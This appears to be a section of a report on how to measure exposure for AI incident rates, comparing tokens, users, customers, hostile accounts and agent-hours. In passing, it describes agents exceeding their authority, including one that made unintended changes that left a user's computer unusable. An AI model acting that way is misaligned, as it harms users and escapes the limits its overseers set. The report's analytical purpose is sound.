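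Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, calculated something close to a rate per message as part of a wider index of incidents and usage. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues caution that a company that invests more in detection finds more violations, so the harm per message may have fallen by more than 12%.

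The numerator and denominator also differ in coverage. The numerator averages three series, two from OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and one from its reports to a US child-protection centre. The denominator is messages from ChatGPT users in general. If OpenAI's European traffic grew more slowly than its traffic elsewhere, European notices per worldwide message could fall even if ChatGPT became no safer. The result also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude a bulk removal of shared links in 2024, which made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. The exclusion was reasonable, since the removal followed a policy change rather than a wave of abuse, but including the removal would have made 2024 look much worse and the improvement much larger.

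### How text becomes tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers commonly build a tokeniser by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

Developers' tokenisers use different samples and vocabularies, so the same text gives different token counts. One tokeniser might keep "misclassified" whole while another splits it into "mis", "class" and "ified". The gap tends to be wider for languages that were scarce in the sample, since the tokeniser has learned fewer of their words. A developer with many customers who write in Kannada could report more tokens than a competitor for identical conversations. If the developer later improved its tokeniser, its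 token count would fall without any change in use.

Differences between tokenisers are a fairly small part of the problem. The amount of text a model processes per request varies much more.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users often see only a summary of these steps or none of them, but they still count towards the token total. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* cites a finding by the testing company Artificial Analysis that one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about 17 times as many tokens as its previous version. If the two versions gave harmful answers equally often, the newer one's harm rate per token would be about 94% lower.

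Repeated input matters most for agents and long conversations. A model does not remember the previous call, so the software normally sends the earlier text again each time. If each call adds *k* new tokens, the first call processes *k* tokens, the second 2*k* and the *n*th *nk*, which gives a total of:

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

The software repair in the table takes 200 calls, each adding 1,000 new tokens. Because each call also includes the earlier text, the total is 20.1 million tokens, although only 200,000 are new. Developers often store the model's processed version of the earlier text and reuse it to avoid repeating the computation. This stored text is called cached input. A developer that counts all of it would report 20.1 million tokens for the repair, while one that leaves it out would report about 200,000. This choice alone would change the incident rate per token by a factor of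 about 100.

Models also convert images and sound into tokens, and each developer has its own way of doing this. Free Press Journal reports that one in five searches in Google's AI Mode involves voice, images or documents.

Finally, token counts include use that nobody requested. A person who types an ordinary search may get an automatic summary, and the tokens used to produce it are counted even if the person never reads it. Trout and colleagues consider Google's totals particularly inflated for this reason. They also note that more efficient models bias the count downward.

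### Published token totals

Google reports two kinds of token total, one for nearly everything its models do for the public and one for customers who use its models directly through the API. The Decoder reported that the first total was more than 980 trillion for June 2025, over twice the total for May. By that autumn it was 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) a month, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a mid-2026 figure of over 3.2 quadrillion a month across all of Google's consumer and developer products.

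The API series is narrower, covering tokens that Google's own models process "via direct API used by our customers" (quoted in Tunguz, 2026). Tunguz gives a rate of 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025 and 10 billion for the fourth. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* reports 22 billion by July 2026, and ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reports 32 billion by October.

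The corresponding figure for OpenAI is 6 billion tokens a minute on its API platform, which OpenAI (2025) announced at its October developer conference. This figure excludes ChatGPT. The table converts the per-minute figures into totals for a 30-day month.

| Total | Date | Stated figure | Trillion tokens per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | June 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 980 |
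| Google, all products | Autumn 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 |
| Google, all products | Mid-2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 |
| Google, API only | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 302 |
| Google, API only | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10 billion a minute | 432 |
| Google, API only | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 950 |
| Google, API only | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 1,382 |
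| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 259 |

Google's overall token total in autumn 2025 was five times OpenAI's figure, but the two companies' API figures for about the same time differed by only a sixth. Even the API comparison assumes that both companies treat cached input and hidden reasoning the same way, which can't be confirmed from Google's one-line definition.

The two Google series also show that direct API use accounted for roughly 23% of the total in autumn 2025. The rest came from other products, including Search. If an analyst wanted to measure, for example, how often Google's models produce dangerous code for programmers, dividing by the overall total would make the rate look too low because it would include a very large number of short summaries.

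Resellers also make the totals harder to compare. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude models. When an Amazon customer uses Claude, the tokens could appear in Anthropic's total, in Amazon's, in both or in neither. An incident involving that customer might count against Anthropic even if Anthropic's total excludes the tokens.

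### Forty times safer on paper

Suppose two developers' models each answer 1 billion questions in a year. One model uses 500 tokens per question, while the other uses 20,000 because it reasons at length. Both models give a harmful answer once in every million questions.

| | Short-answer model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
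| Harmful answers per million questions | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens | 500 billion | 20 trillion |
| Harmful answers per billion tokens | 2 | 0.05 |

The reasoning model looks 40 times safer when incidents are counted per token, but a person who asks either model a question runs the same risk. The extra tokens are hidden reasoning, and users are not exposed to them as a passenger is exposed to an extra mile of road. Longer reasoning might make answers safer in practice, but a rate per question would show that improvement without being distorted by the number of tokens.

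Token counts are also easy to inflate. A developer could lower its incident rate by making its models reason for longer by default, or by counting cached input that it had previously left out. Only the first would use more computing power.

### The case for tokens

Tokens have practical advantages over queries. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, as Hindustan Times explains, so the company needs accurate records and customers have a reason to dispute a wrong bill. An auditor could also check those billing records. Individual subscribers, however, pay a fixed monthly price, so they have no such reason to check their token counts.

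Every developer of language models can count tokens, but a company that mostly serves consumers through a chatbot and one that mostly serves businesses through an API have no common count of messages. Token counts can also include internal use. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes an estimate from October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A denominator based on customers' messages would omit this use, even though SB 53 covers incidents during internal use. A developer's hardware also limits how many tokens it can process.

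Tokens fit some incidents better than queries do. A request for a 100-page technical manual gives a model many more chances to include a dangerous error than a request for one sentence, and counting both as one query ignores the difference. Security flaws in generated code should likewise increase with the amount of code. The appropriate count in these cases is of the text the model delivers, excluding hidden reasoning, the user's input and anything the model rereads. If developers published counts of delivered tokens separately, much of the distortion in the forty-fold example would disappear. Differences between tokenisers would remain, but they are small by comparison.

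### Long agent runs

Neither queries nor tokens measure exposure well for incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority. Every action is an opportunity to do something harmful, but a count of calls doesn't reflect how much harm each could do, since reading a file and deleting a database can each take one call.

Measuring incidents per call or per token also makes a more efficient agent look more dangerous. Suppose a new agent completes the software repair in 50 calls instead of 200, still adding 1,000 tokens per call. By the formula above, it processes 1.275 million tokens instead of 20.1 million. If both agents damage a customer's system once in every 100,000 repairs, the new agent's incident rate is four times higher per call and nearly 16 times higher per token. Counting the programmers' messages avoids this problem, but then a two-minute repair and a month of unsupervised work count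 as equal exposure.

### Counts from outside the companies

The largest part of this activity that outsiders can observe in tokens passes through routing services such as OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. Because OpenRouter handles traffic for competing models, it can compare their use without relying on each company's announcements. Researchers have studied a dataset of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, slightly less than Google's models processed in an average day by mid-2026. The data cover only customers who choose to use the service, which excludes ChatGPT and businesses that buy directly from a developer. If OpenRouter's customers favour cheaper models or switch models more often than others do, even the relative shares of different companies will be misleading.

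Web-traffic panels estimate visits to sites, so they measure consumer chatbot use better than business use. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* reports an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that Claude had only 2% of ChatGPT's traffic in spring 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $3 billion, roughly a quarter of the $12 billion that OpenAI expected for the whole year, and most of it came from selling models to other companies. Revenue is a poor measure of use, but the gap between 2% and a quarter suggests that the panel missed most of Anthropic's activity. Dividing incidents by web visits would therefore make Anthropic look far more dangerous than OpenAI for the same number of incidents.

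Google has published a total for its searches, 5 trillion a year, which allows a rough test of how accurate outside estimates can be. Samaa TV cites two estimates from marketing firms, of 13.7 billion and 16.4 billion searches a day, as support for Google's figure. The first equals 5 trillion divided by 365, so it may just be the company's number restated. The second, from SparkToro and Datos, is about 20% higher. An error of that size would be tolerable in an incident rate, but outsiders have had decades to develop ways of measuring search, and a search is much easier to define than a query to an agent.

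Epoch AI has a more direct source for ChatGPT. Its usage series draws on chat histories shared by 5,000 US members of a YouGov survey panel, covering December 2022 to December 2025, so it doesn't depend on people's memories. But the panel includes only people who used ChatGPT in 2026, so anyone who tried it in 2023 and gave up is missing. The series will therefore understate early use and overstate growth. It also doesn't cover users outside the US, and people who agree to share their histories may differ from those who refuse.

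Polls can cover people who use any chatbot. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,015 US adults in October 2026, using a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. Such a poll can estimate how many Americans use AI, but it's less suited to estimating how much they use it. The message question in Epoch AI's other survey offers broad ranges, such as 11 to 50 messages a week. People also cannot report the calls an agent makes for them.

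Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* describes a dataset of usage, revenue and spending figures for frontier companies. Having these figures in one place makes comparison easier, but a message total that came from OpenAI is still OpenAI's own claim.

Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, makes the same criticism of AI companies' usage reports. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," she told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools conversations from seven existing datasets whose contributors agreed to share them. These records can help researchers estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer within the sample, but not how many conversations other people had.

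## Active users and API customers

Developers can also count users and API customers instead of measuring how much their models are used. Such a count gives equal weight to light and heavy users, and to small and large API customers. This loses information when each answer carries its own risk, but it suits harms that develop gradually in a person, such as dependence on a chatbot.

### Daily, weekly and monthly users

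Companies usually count active users over a day, a week or about 30 days. A longer period includes more people, but how many more depends on how often people use the service. In the invented example below, 60 million people use the first service every day, and 240 million people use the second once every four weeks.

| Millions of users | Everyday service | Occasional service |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 60 | 8.6 |
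| Weekly | 60 | 60 |
| Four-weekly | 60 | 240 |

The two services have the same number of weekly users, but the first has seven times as many daily users and the second has four times as many users over four weeks. No fixed factor converts one count into another. Without knowing how often people return, an analyst can say only that a 30-day count is between one and about 4.3 times the average weekly count.

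That range is wide enough to prevent a useful comparison of the two largest chatbots. Sacra, which profiles private companies, reports that Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly active users on 2 November 2026. Google's figure for the Gemini app a month earlier was one billion users. If that is a monthly count, the weekly count could be anywhere from about 230 million to 1 billion, and ChatGPT's weekly audience could be anywhere from 1.2 to five times as large as Gemini's.

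A daily figure would narrow the range, because the ratio of daily to weekly users shows how often people come back. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports both daily and weekly users reaching all-time highs, but that doesn't give the ratio.

Even a well-defined weekly count must be adjusted before it can serve as a denominator, because incident reports cover a longer period. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users earlier in 2026, according to the business news site Verdict. If growth was steady, the average between that figure and November's was about 1.05 billion. Dividing a year's incidents by the November count instead would understate the rate by about an eighth. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by adding up the time each person was exposed. The equivalent here would be user-weeks, the sum of the weekly counts over the year.

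### Accounts and people

Most services count accounts rather than people. Someone with separate work and personal accounts is counted twice, while a family that shares a login is counted once. People who use a service without logging in may not be counted at all, and logged-out use can be substantial. The European Commission's list of large online services gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users a month in the EU and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. One person can make several visits, so the two figures can't be added, and the number of people behind the second is unknown.

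"Active" also needs a definition. Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023) quotes Facebook's, which covers registered and logged-in users who visited in the last 30 days. For a chatbot, that definition would include people who open the app without sending a message and so aren't exposed to any model output. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers when it had 900 million weekly users, so using subscribers instead of weekly users as the denominator would make the incident rate about 18 times higher.

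The most recent figures from three large developers use different units:

| Developer | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion | Weekly active users of ChatGPT | November 2026 |
| Google | 1 billion | Users of the Gemini app | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | More than 11,900 | Customers that brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months | September 2026 |

Anthropic's figure comes from its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It counts organisations by how much they spend, which makes sense for a company that sells mainly to businesses, but there is no basis for comparing it with the other two figures.

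### The Digital Services Act count

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines to publish a user count at least once every six months. The count is their average monthly active recipients in the Union over the past six months. If a service reaches 45 million, the European Commission can designate it as a very large online platform or search engine, which brings heavier duties.

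The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which is non-binding guidance, defines an active recipient of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and seen the results, whether or not they are registered. Where possible, providers should count a person who uses several devices or web addresses only once, but the law gives them no permission to track people for this purpose. They may also exclude bots they can identify.

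This definition is better than most that companies offer voluntarily, since it counts only people who used the service. But one passage is ambiguous because it describes a number that reflects everyone who engaged with the service at least once in the six months, while the Act requires a monthly average. Someone who used the service in only one of the six months adds one to the first count and one-sixth to the second.

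OpenAI publishes the user count for ChatGPT search, the part of ChatGPT that searches the web. The first two figures in the table come from Gülen's *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), the third from Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and the fourth from the Commission's list. The latest figure is on OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

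| Period or date of disclosure | Average monthly recipients in the EU (millions) |
|---|---|
| Six months to 31 October 2024 | 11.2 |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 |
| Disclosed by October 2025 | 120.4 |
| Listed at designation, August 2026 | 159.1 |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 |

The first increase is too large to come from new users alone. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide roughly doubled over all of 2024, while the European search count nearly quadrupled from one reporting period to the next. Much of the rise presumably came from existing users who started using search, or whose questions ChatGPT started answering with a search.

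The distinction is easy to miss because the Commission's list gives the 159.1 million under the name "ChatGPT". Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about their loneliness without ever triggering a web search is exposed to the harms of conversation but does not belong in the count. Similarly, the list's 51.7 million WhatsApp users are only those who use its Channels feature, not everyone who sends messages with it, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains.

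On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on the grounds that it is a hybrid service that responds to queries partly by searching the web. Lawyers had disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a search engine, since it composes answers instead of returning a list of links. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the designation was the first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

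The average user count that OpenAI reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has an official status that ChatGPT's weekly figure lacks. However, the European Commission lists such counts as reported by the providers and reserves its own assessment of their methods. OpenAI warns that it calculated the average solely to comply with the DSA and that nobody should use it for other purposes. Outside checks are crude. In 2023, Access Now compared Facebook's own figure of 255 million users with an outside figure of more than 400 million, but the larger figure covered all of Europe, not just the EU, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to geography.

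Under the DSA, a service near 45 million users has a reason to count them conservatively, because a higher number could bring designation, whereas a developer that wants a low incident rate has a reason to count generously. If a regulator used the same published number for both purposes, the two incentives would partly offset each other. The offset would be weak for ChatGPT, which is now so far above the threshold that a few million users more or less would not change its status.

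The DSA count roughly covers the people who could be affected by incidents in which ChatGPT gives someone in the EU harmful information from the web. It can't yet be used to compare developers, because the Commission's list has no entry for Anthropic or for Google's Gemini app. Google's entries are for Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. Smaller search engines must also publish counts, so if the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT extends to other chatbots that search the web, their developers may have to do the same.

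### Business users in the AI Act

Annex XIII of the AI Act also refers to numbers of users, but as a factor in deciding whether a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A model can be in that class because of its capabilities, or because the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider in that decision, starting with the number of parameters (the values set during training), the data and the training compute.

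In the text reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the last two criteria concern reach. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 "registered business users established in the Union". Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

The presumption covers only a model's impact on the internal market, so having 10,000 business users does not automatically put the model in the systemic-risk class. The model only has to be made available to these users, so a company that registered and tried it once counts as much as a hospital that runs every scan through it. The threshold is a rough test of whether a model is widespread, but it can't be used to compare two developers that have both passed it. The words "registered" and "established in the Union" would also exclude consumers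 who don't log in and businesses elsewhere.

### From weekly users to conversations about self-harm

A user count can be a starting point for estimating something closer to the real exposure. Mengesha and colleagues did this for US users who turned to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found no public source with complete data on how many of these conversations took place in 2024 and in 2025, or on how many of them included a response that encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them, so they estimated both.

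1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which were 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and drew straight lines between the known points.
2. They assumed that 18% of those users were in the US and scaled the result up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
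3. They multiplied by 0.15%. In October 2025 OpenAI had reported that about this share of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Adding up the months gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied by the share of "undesired" responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests of successive models. It was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

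For December 2025, for example, 18% of 850 million users is 153 million. Dividing that by a traffic share of about 63% gives 243 million, and 0.15% of that is roughly 365,000 conversations a week. At a rate of 8%, about 29,000 of those conversations would have included an undesired response.

Over the two years, exposure tripled and harm rose by two-thirds, so harm per exposed conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. (They print the ratio as 3/1.7. It should be 1.7/3, which gives roughly the 0.55 that they report.)

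The user counts affect this result only by giving more weight to months with more users. Harm is exposure multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure leaves a weighted average of OpenAI's response figures. If the true share of at-risk users were 1.5% instead of 0.15%, both totals would be ten times larger, but the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%.

The fall therefore depends mainly on the response figures, which have their own weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, which may well produce more bad responses than ordinary ones, so 60% could be too high a starting point. Mengesha and colleagues also had no data for models older than GPT-4o, derived some percentages from charts and relative changes, and assumed that everyone used the default model. Models also do worse in long conversations, and several of the deaths that led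 to lawsuits followed thousands of messages.

The boldest assumption is that one company's numbers apply to all the others, and it matters more as that company's share of users falls. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share at around 80% at the start of the period and 60% at the end. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) reports a steeper decline in ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic, from 86.7% to 64.5% in 12 months. By those figures, traffic to all other services combined rose from 15% to 55% of ChatGPT's. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

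If chatbots other than ChatGPT had not improved and had kept giving undesired responses 60% of the time, there would have been about 5.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million, and the rate would have fallen to about 43% instead of 33%. (This assumes that ChatGPT's share fell steadily from 75% to 63% during the year.) The rate falls in both cases, but the method cannot be used to compare developers because it assigns them all the same rate, even if one company's chatbot was several times worse than another's.

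The exposure estimate does not show whether suicidal conversations became more or less common among users. Mengesha and colleagues applied a single percentage from October 2025 to every month back to January 2024, so estimated exposure triples because the number of users triples. They also counted each at-risk user as having one such conversation a week, although some people have several and others continue the same one for weeks.

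The estimated yearly total rises from 2.4 million to 4 million harmful conversations, but the same assumptions imply that harm was falling steeply by the end of the period. Repeating the calculation month by month, with straight-line growth in users, gives about 640,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and 130,000 in December. Nearly four-fifths of the year's total falls before August, when GPT-5 replaced the older model. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reversals of this kind.

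The paper's own simulation gives only modest confidence in the trend. It allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The trend came out as mitigating in 58.6% of cases, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%. The simulation drew harm and exposure independently, even though one is calculated from the other, so it probably overstates the uncertainty that comes from user counts. But it doesn't test whether OpenAI's response figures apply to other companies' users.

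Press reports would have been no substitute. After removing duplicates and reports that described a general problem, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in the OECD's incident monitor for 2024 and three entries, covering four cases, for 2025. These cases involved actual physical harm, which is much rarer than bad responses, so they are not directly comparable with millions of conversations, but the comparison does show how little of this activity is publicly reported.

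### Checking users against surveys

One check on the second step of the calculation is Forrester's 2026 consumer survey, which found that 47% of US online adults use ChatGPT, according to its *OpenAI’s Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them*. The US has roughly 265 million adults, so even if all of them were online, that would be about 125 million people. Mengesha and colleagues' inputs imply 153 million weekly US users at the end of 2025. Teenagers and people with two accounts could explain some of the difference, but the 18% share may also be too high.

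Surveys also show how much the services' audiences overlap. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information. Of those, about 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% Gemini, so at least 19% of them had used both. Adding the developers' user counts would count those people twice and overstate the number of people at risk. Counting them twice is acceptable when the exposure is conversations, because someone can have a dangerous conversation on each service.

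The choice of population matters far more than these errors. Another survey found that 35% of US adults under 50 used AI tools at least once a week for mental health support, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers only conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An analyst could divide the same number of deaths by all weekly users, by those who seek emotional support or by those who show explicit signs, and the last rate would be more than 600 times the first. All three rates can be useful, as long as comparisons between developers use the same population.

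An average user count may also hide how many users are at high risk. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Character AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT. But it is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with them. For these cases, dividing by the number of teenage users would be more informative than dividing by either company's total, though the developers would need to know their users' ages.

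### A hobbyist and a bank

API customers vary in size much more than individual users do. According to Anthropic's prospectus, at the end of September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. More than 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. By comparison, Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding.

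The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for the first six months was $16.29 billion, so those five must have paid roughly $4 billion or more in total. If all five left, the number of large customers would fall by only 0.04%, but activity might fall by about a quarter. If incidents are proportional to activity, the incident rate per customer would also fall by about a quarter, even though Claude had not changed.

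Counting only customers above a spending threshold excludes hobbyists but makes the count depend on prices. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A company that had spent $150,000 a year on a fixed amount of work would now spend $90,000 and drop out of the count, even though its exposure had not changed. Growth has far outweighed this effect, since Anthropic had only about 950 such customers a year earlier.

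A customer count is a suitable denominator for a few types of incident, such as the theft of API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use the model. A thief who steals a key can run up bills or misuse the model in the customer's name. If customers protect their keys about equally well, thefts should roughly double when the number of customers doubles. The number of keys would be a better denominator, though, because a large company may issue hundreds of them.

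### Behind the reseller

Many businesses buy Claude through Google, Amazon or Microsoft rather than directly from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains that these cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If Anthropic counted each cloud company as one customer, three customers would account for about half of its revenue.

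Anthropic's own figures suggest that it does not count Amazon, Google and Microsoft as customers. It states that no single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This could hardly be true if the three companies were customers, because even an equal split of the 48% would give each of them 16%. Anthropic must therefore either count the organisations that buy through the cloud companies or leave those sales out of its customer statistics, which would omit nearly half of the activity. Another developer might make the opposite choice, and the two developers' customer counts would then differ for reasons unrelated to use.

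A business that buys access to Claude through a cloud company may not be the end user either. It may be a software firm that sells a writing assistant to schools, in which case the pupils are the people exposed. Anthropic's counts of customers and Claude users both leave those pupils out. If the assistant gives a pupil dangerous advice, an analyst who divides incidents by either count is using a population that excludes that pupil.

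The prospectus is still among the better sources for customer counts, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action, but it is not independently confirmed. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, states that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the regulator has not assessed its accuracy or adequacy. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has delayed its own listing until 2027, so a comparable document from the largest chatbot company may not appear soon.

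### Hostile accounts

For deliberate misuse, the relevant population is the accounts whose holders intend harm, so a total customer count is of little use. For example, the Chinese-linked group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to carry out an espionage campaign. The campaign could not have happened without the group's accounts, but adding or removing them would make no visible difference to Anthropic's customer total.

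Two developers with equally effective safeguards can have different incident rates per user. Suppose each has 100 million users, but the first attracts 1,000 hostile accounts and the second 100, perhaps because the first has the better programming agent. If each hostile account makes one attempt and both developers stop 98% of attempts, the first has 20 incidents and the second has two, so the first's rate per user is ten times higher. The rate per hostile account is 2% for both, but neither developer knows how many hostile accounts it has.

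Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with voice-cloning fraud. To classify the trend, they had to treat the general population as the exposed group instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, and they call the result "a rather weak denominator".

Developers ban accounts they judge to be hostile, but the number of bans depends on both how many hostile accounts there are and what share of them the developer catches. A developer that bans 10,000 accounts could have missed 1,000 hostile accounts out of 11,000, or 90,000 out of 100,000.

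The number of bans also counts accounts rather than attackers. Someone who opens a new account after each ban could appear in the total a dozen times, and most bans may be for spam or fraud largely unrelated to the incidents the laws cover. If bans were the denominator, a developer could lower its incident rate by banning more harmless customers. Bans are more useful as evidence of effort, but only when the developer also publishes the reasons for them and how many it reversed on appeal.

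Checking a random sample of accounts would avoid some of these problems, but hostile accounts are probably too rare for this to work well. If one account in 100,000 were hostile, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none. A sample would need about 300,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it, which is difficult when an attacker presents the work as legitimate security testing.

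### When the customer holds the facts

When a model runs inside a customer's product, the information needed to calculate an incident rate is usually split between two or three companies. Trout and colleagues distinguish the company that provides the model, the company that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent. When a hospital's software gives the wrong advice about a patient, the model's developer may see an ordinary request and answer. The hospital knows that the patient was harmed and how many other patients the software assessed that month. The software company may know which model was running and what instructions it had received.

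The developer's incident count then depends on how readily its customers report incidents, which probably varies with their size. A bank that spends $10 million a year probably has a contact at the developer and lawyers who read the contract, while a hobbyist whose app misleads someone may never report it.

Customers' incidents are also not independent of each other. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and warn that a defect in one provider's model can spread to everyone who relies on it. If an update introduced an error that harmed people through the products of 300 customers, the developer might receive 300 reports for a single fault. Calculating how much the count varies by chance as if these reports were separate events, as is usual, would badly understate the uncertainty. Publishing the number of distinct faults next to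 the number of customers affected would help, since the first depends more on the model and the second on how widely people use it.

Insurers may be the first to combine data on incidents with data on AI use. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool public and private data on policyholders' incidents in a shared database and work with model developers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. An insurer with both kinds of data could calculate incidents per loan decision or per patient for the businesses it covers. These rates would exclude uninsured customers, probably including most hobbyists, and the public would see them only if insurers published them.

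## Agent-hours

Agent-hours add up the running time of all of a developer's agents. Ten agents that each run for six minutes log one agent-hour in total, as does a single agent that runs for 60 minutes. The total for a period can be worked out in two ways:

agent-hours = sum of all running times = average number of agents running at once × hours in the period

A developer with many agents can estimate agent-hours more easily by counting the running agents every few minutes than by timing each one.

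Agent-hours are meant for incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, which can happen only while it is running. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable.

### What counts as running

Agents spend much of their time waiting. If an agent asks for permission at 6 p.m. and the programmer replies at 9 a.m., a developer that counts from the start of the task to the end adds 15 hours for the wait, while one that counts only the time when the model or its tools are working adds almost nothing. Counting working time is better because a waiting agent takes no actions. It is also harder to inflate, since a developer could raise its start-to-end total at very little cost by leaving thousands of idle agents open.

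Agents that delegate work raise a similar problem. If a coordinating agent waits for an hour while nine others work, the total is nine or ten agent-hours, depending on whether waiting counts. Apart from waiting time, dividing a task among several agents does not change the total if the amount of work stays the same.

### Runs, tool calls and human hours

The three main alternatives to agent-hours are runs, tool calls and equivalent human hours. A run is one agent's attempt at a task, from start to finish. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Equivalent human hours are the time a skilled person would need for the same work. The invented figures below compare two agents that repair the same software with a third that watches an inbox for a day.

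| | Slow repair agent | Fast repair agent | Inbox agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours, including waiting | 4 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls | 200 | 50 | 2 |
| Equivalent human hours | 8 | 8 | 0.1 |

Agent-hours make an efficient agent look more dangerous, as calls and tokens do. If both repair agents damage a customer's system once in every 100,000 repairs, the fast one's incident rate per agent-hour is eight times higher. Similarly, if new hardware doubled the speed of a developer's agents, the developer's incident rate per agent-hour would double even if the agents did the same work. The inbox agent lowers the rate, because it adds 24 hours to the denominator and almost no risk.

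Equivalent human hours do not depend on how fast a model works, but someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken. Readers can also easily mistake them for running time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR's measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. The model may finish such a task much sooner.

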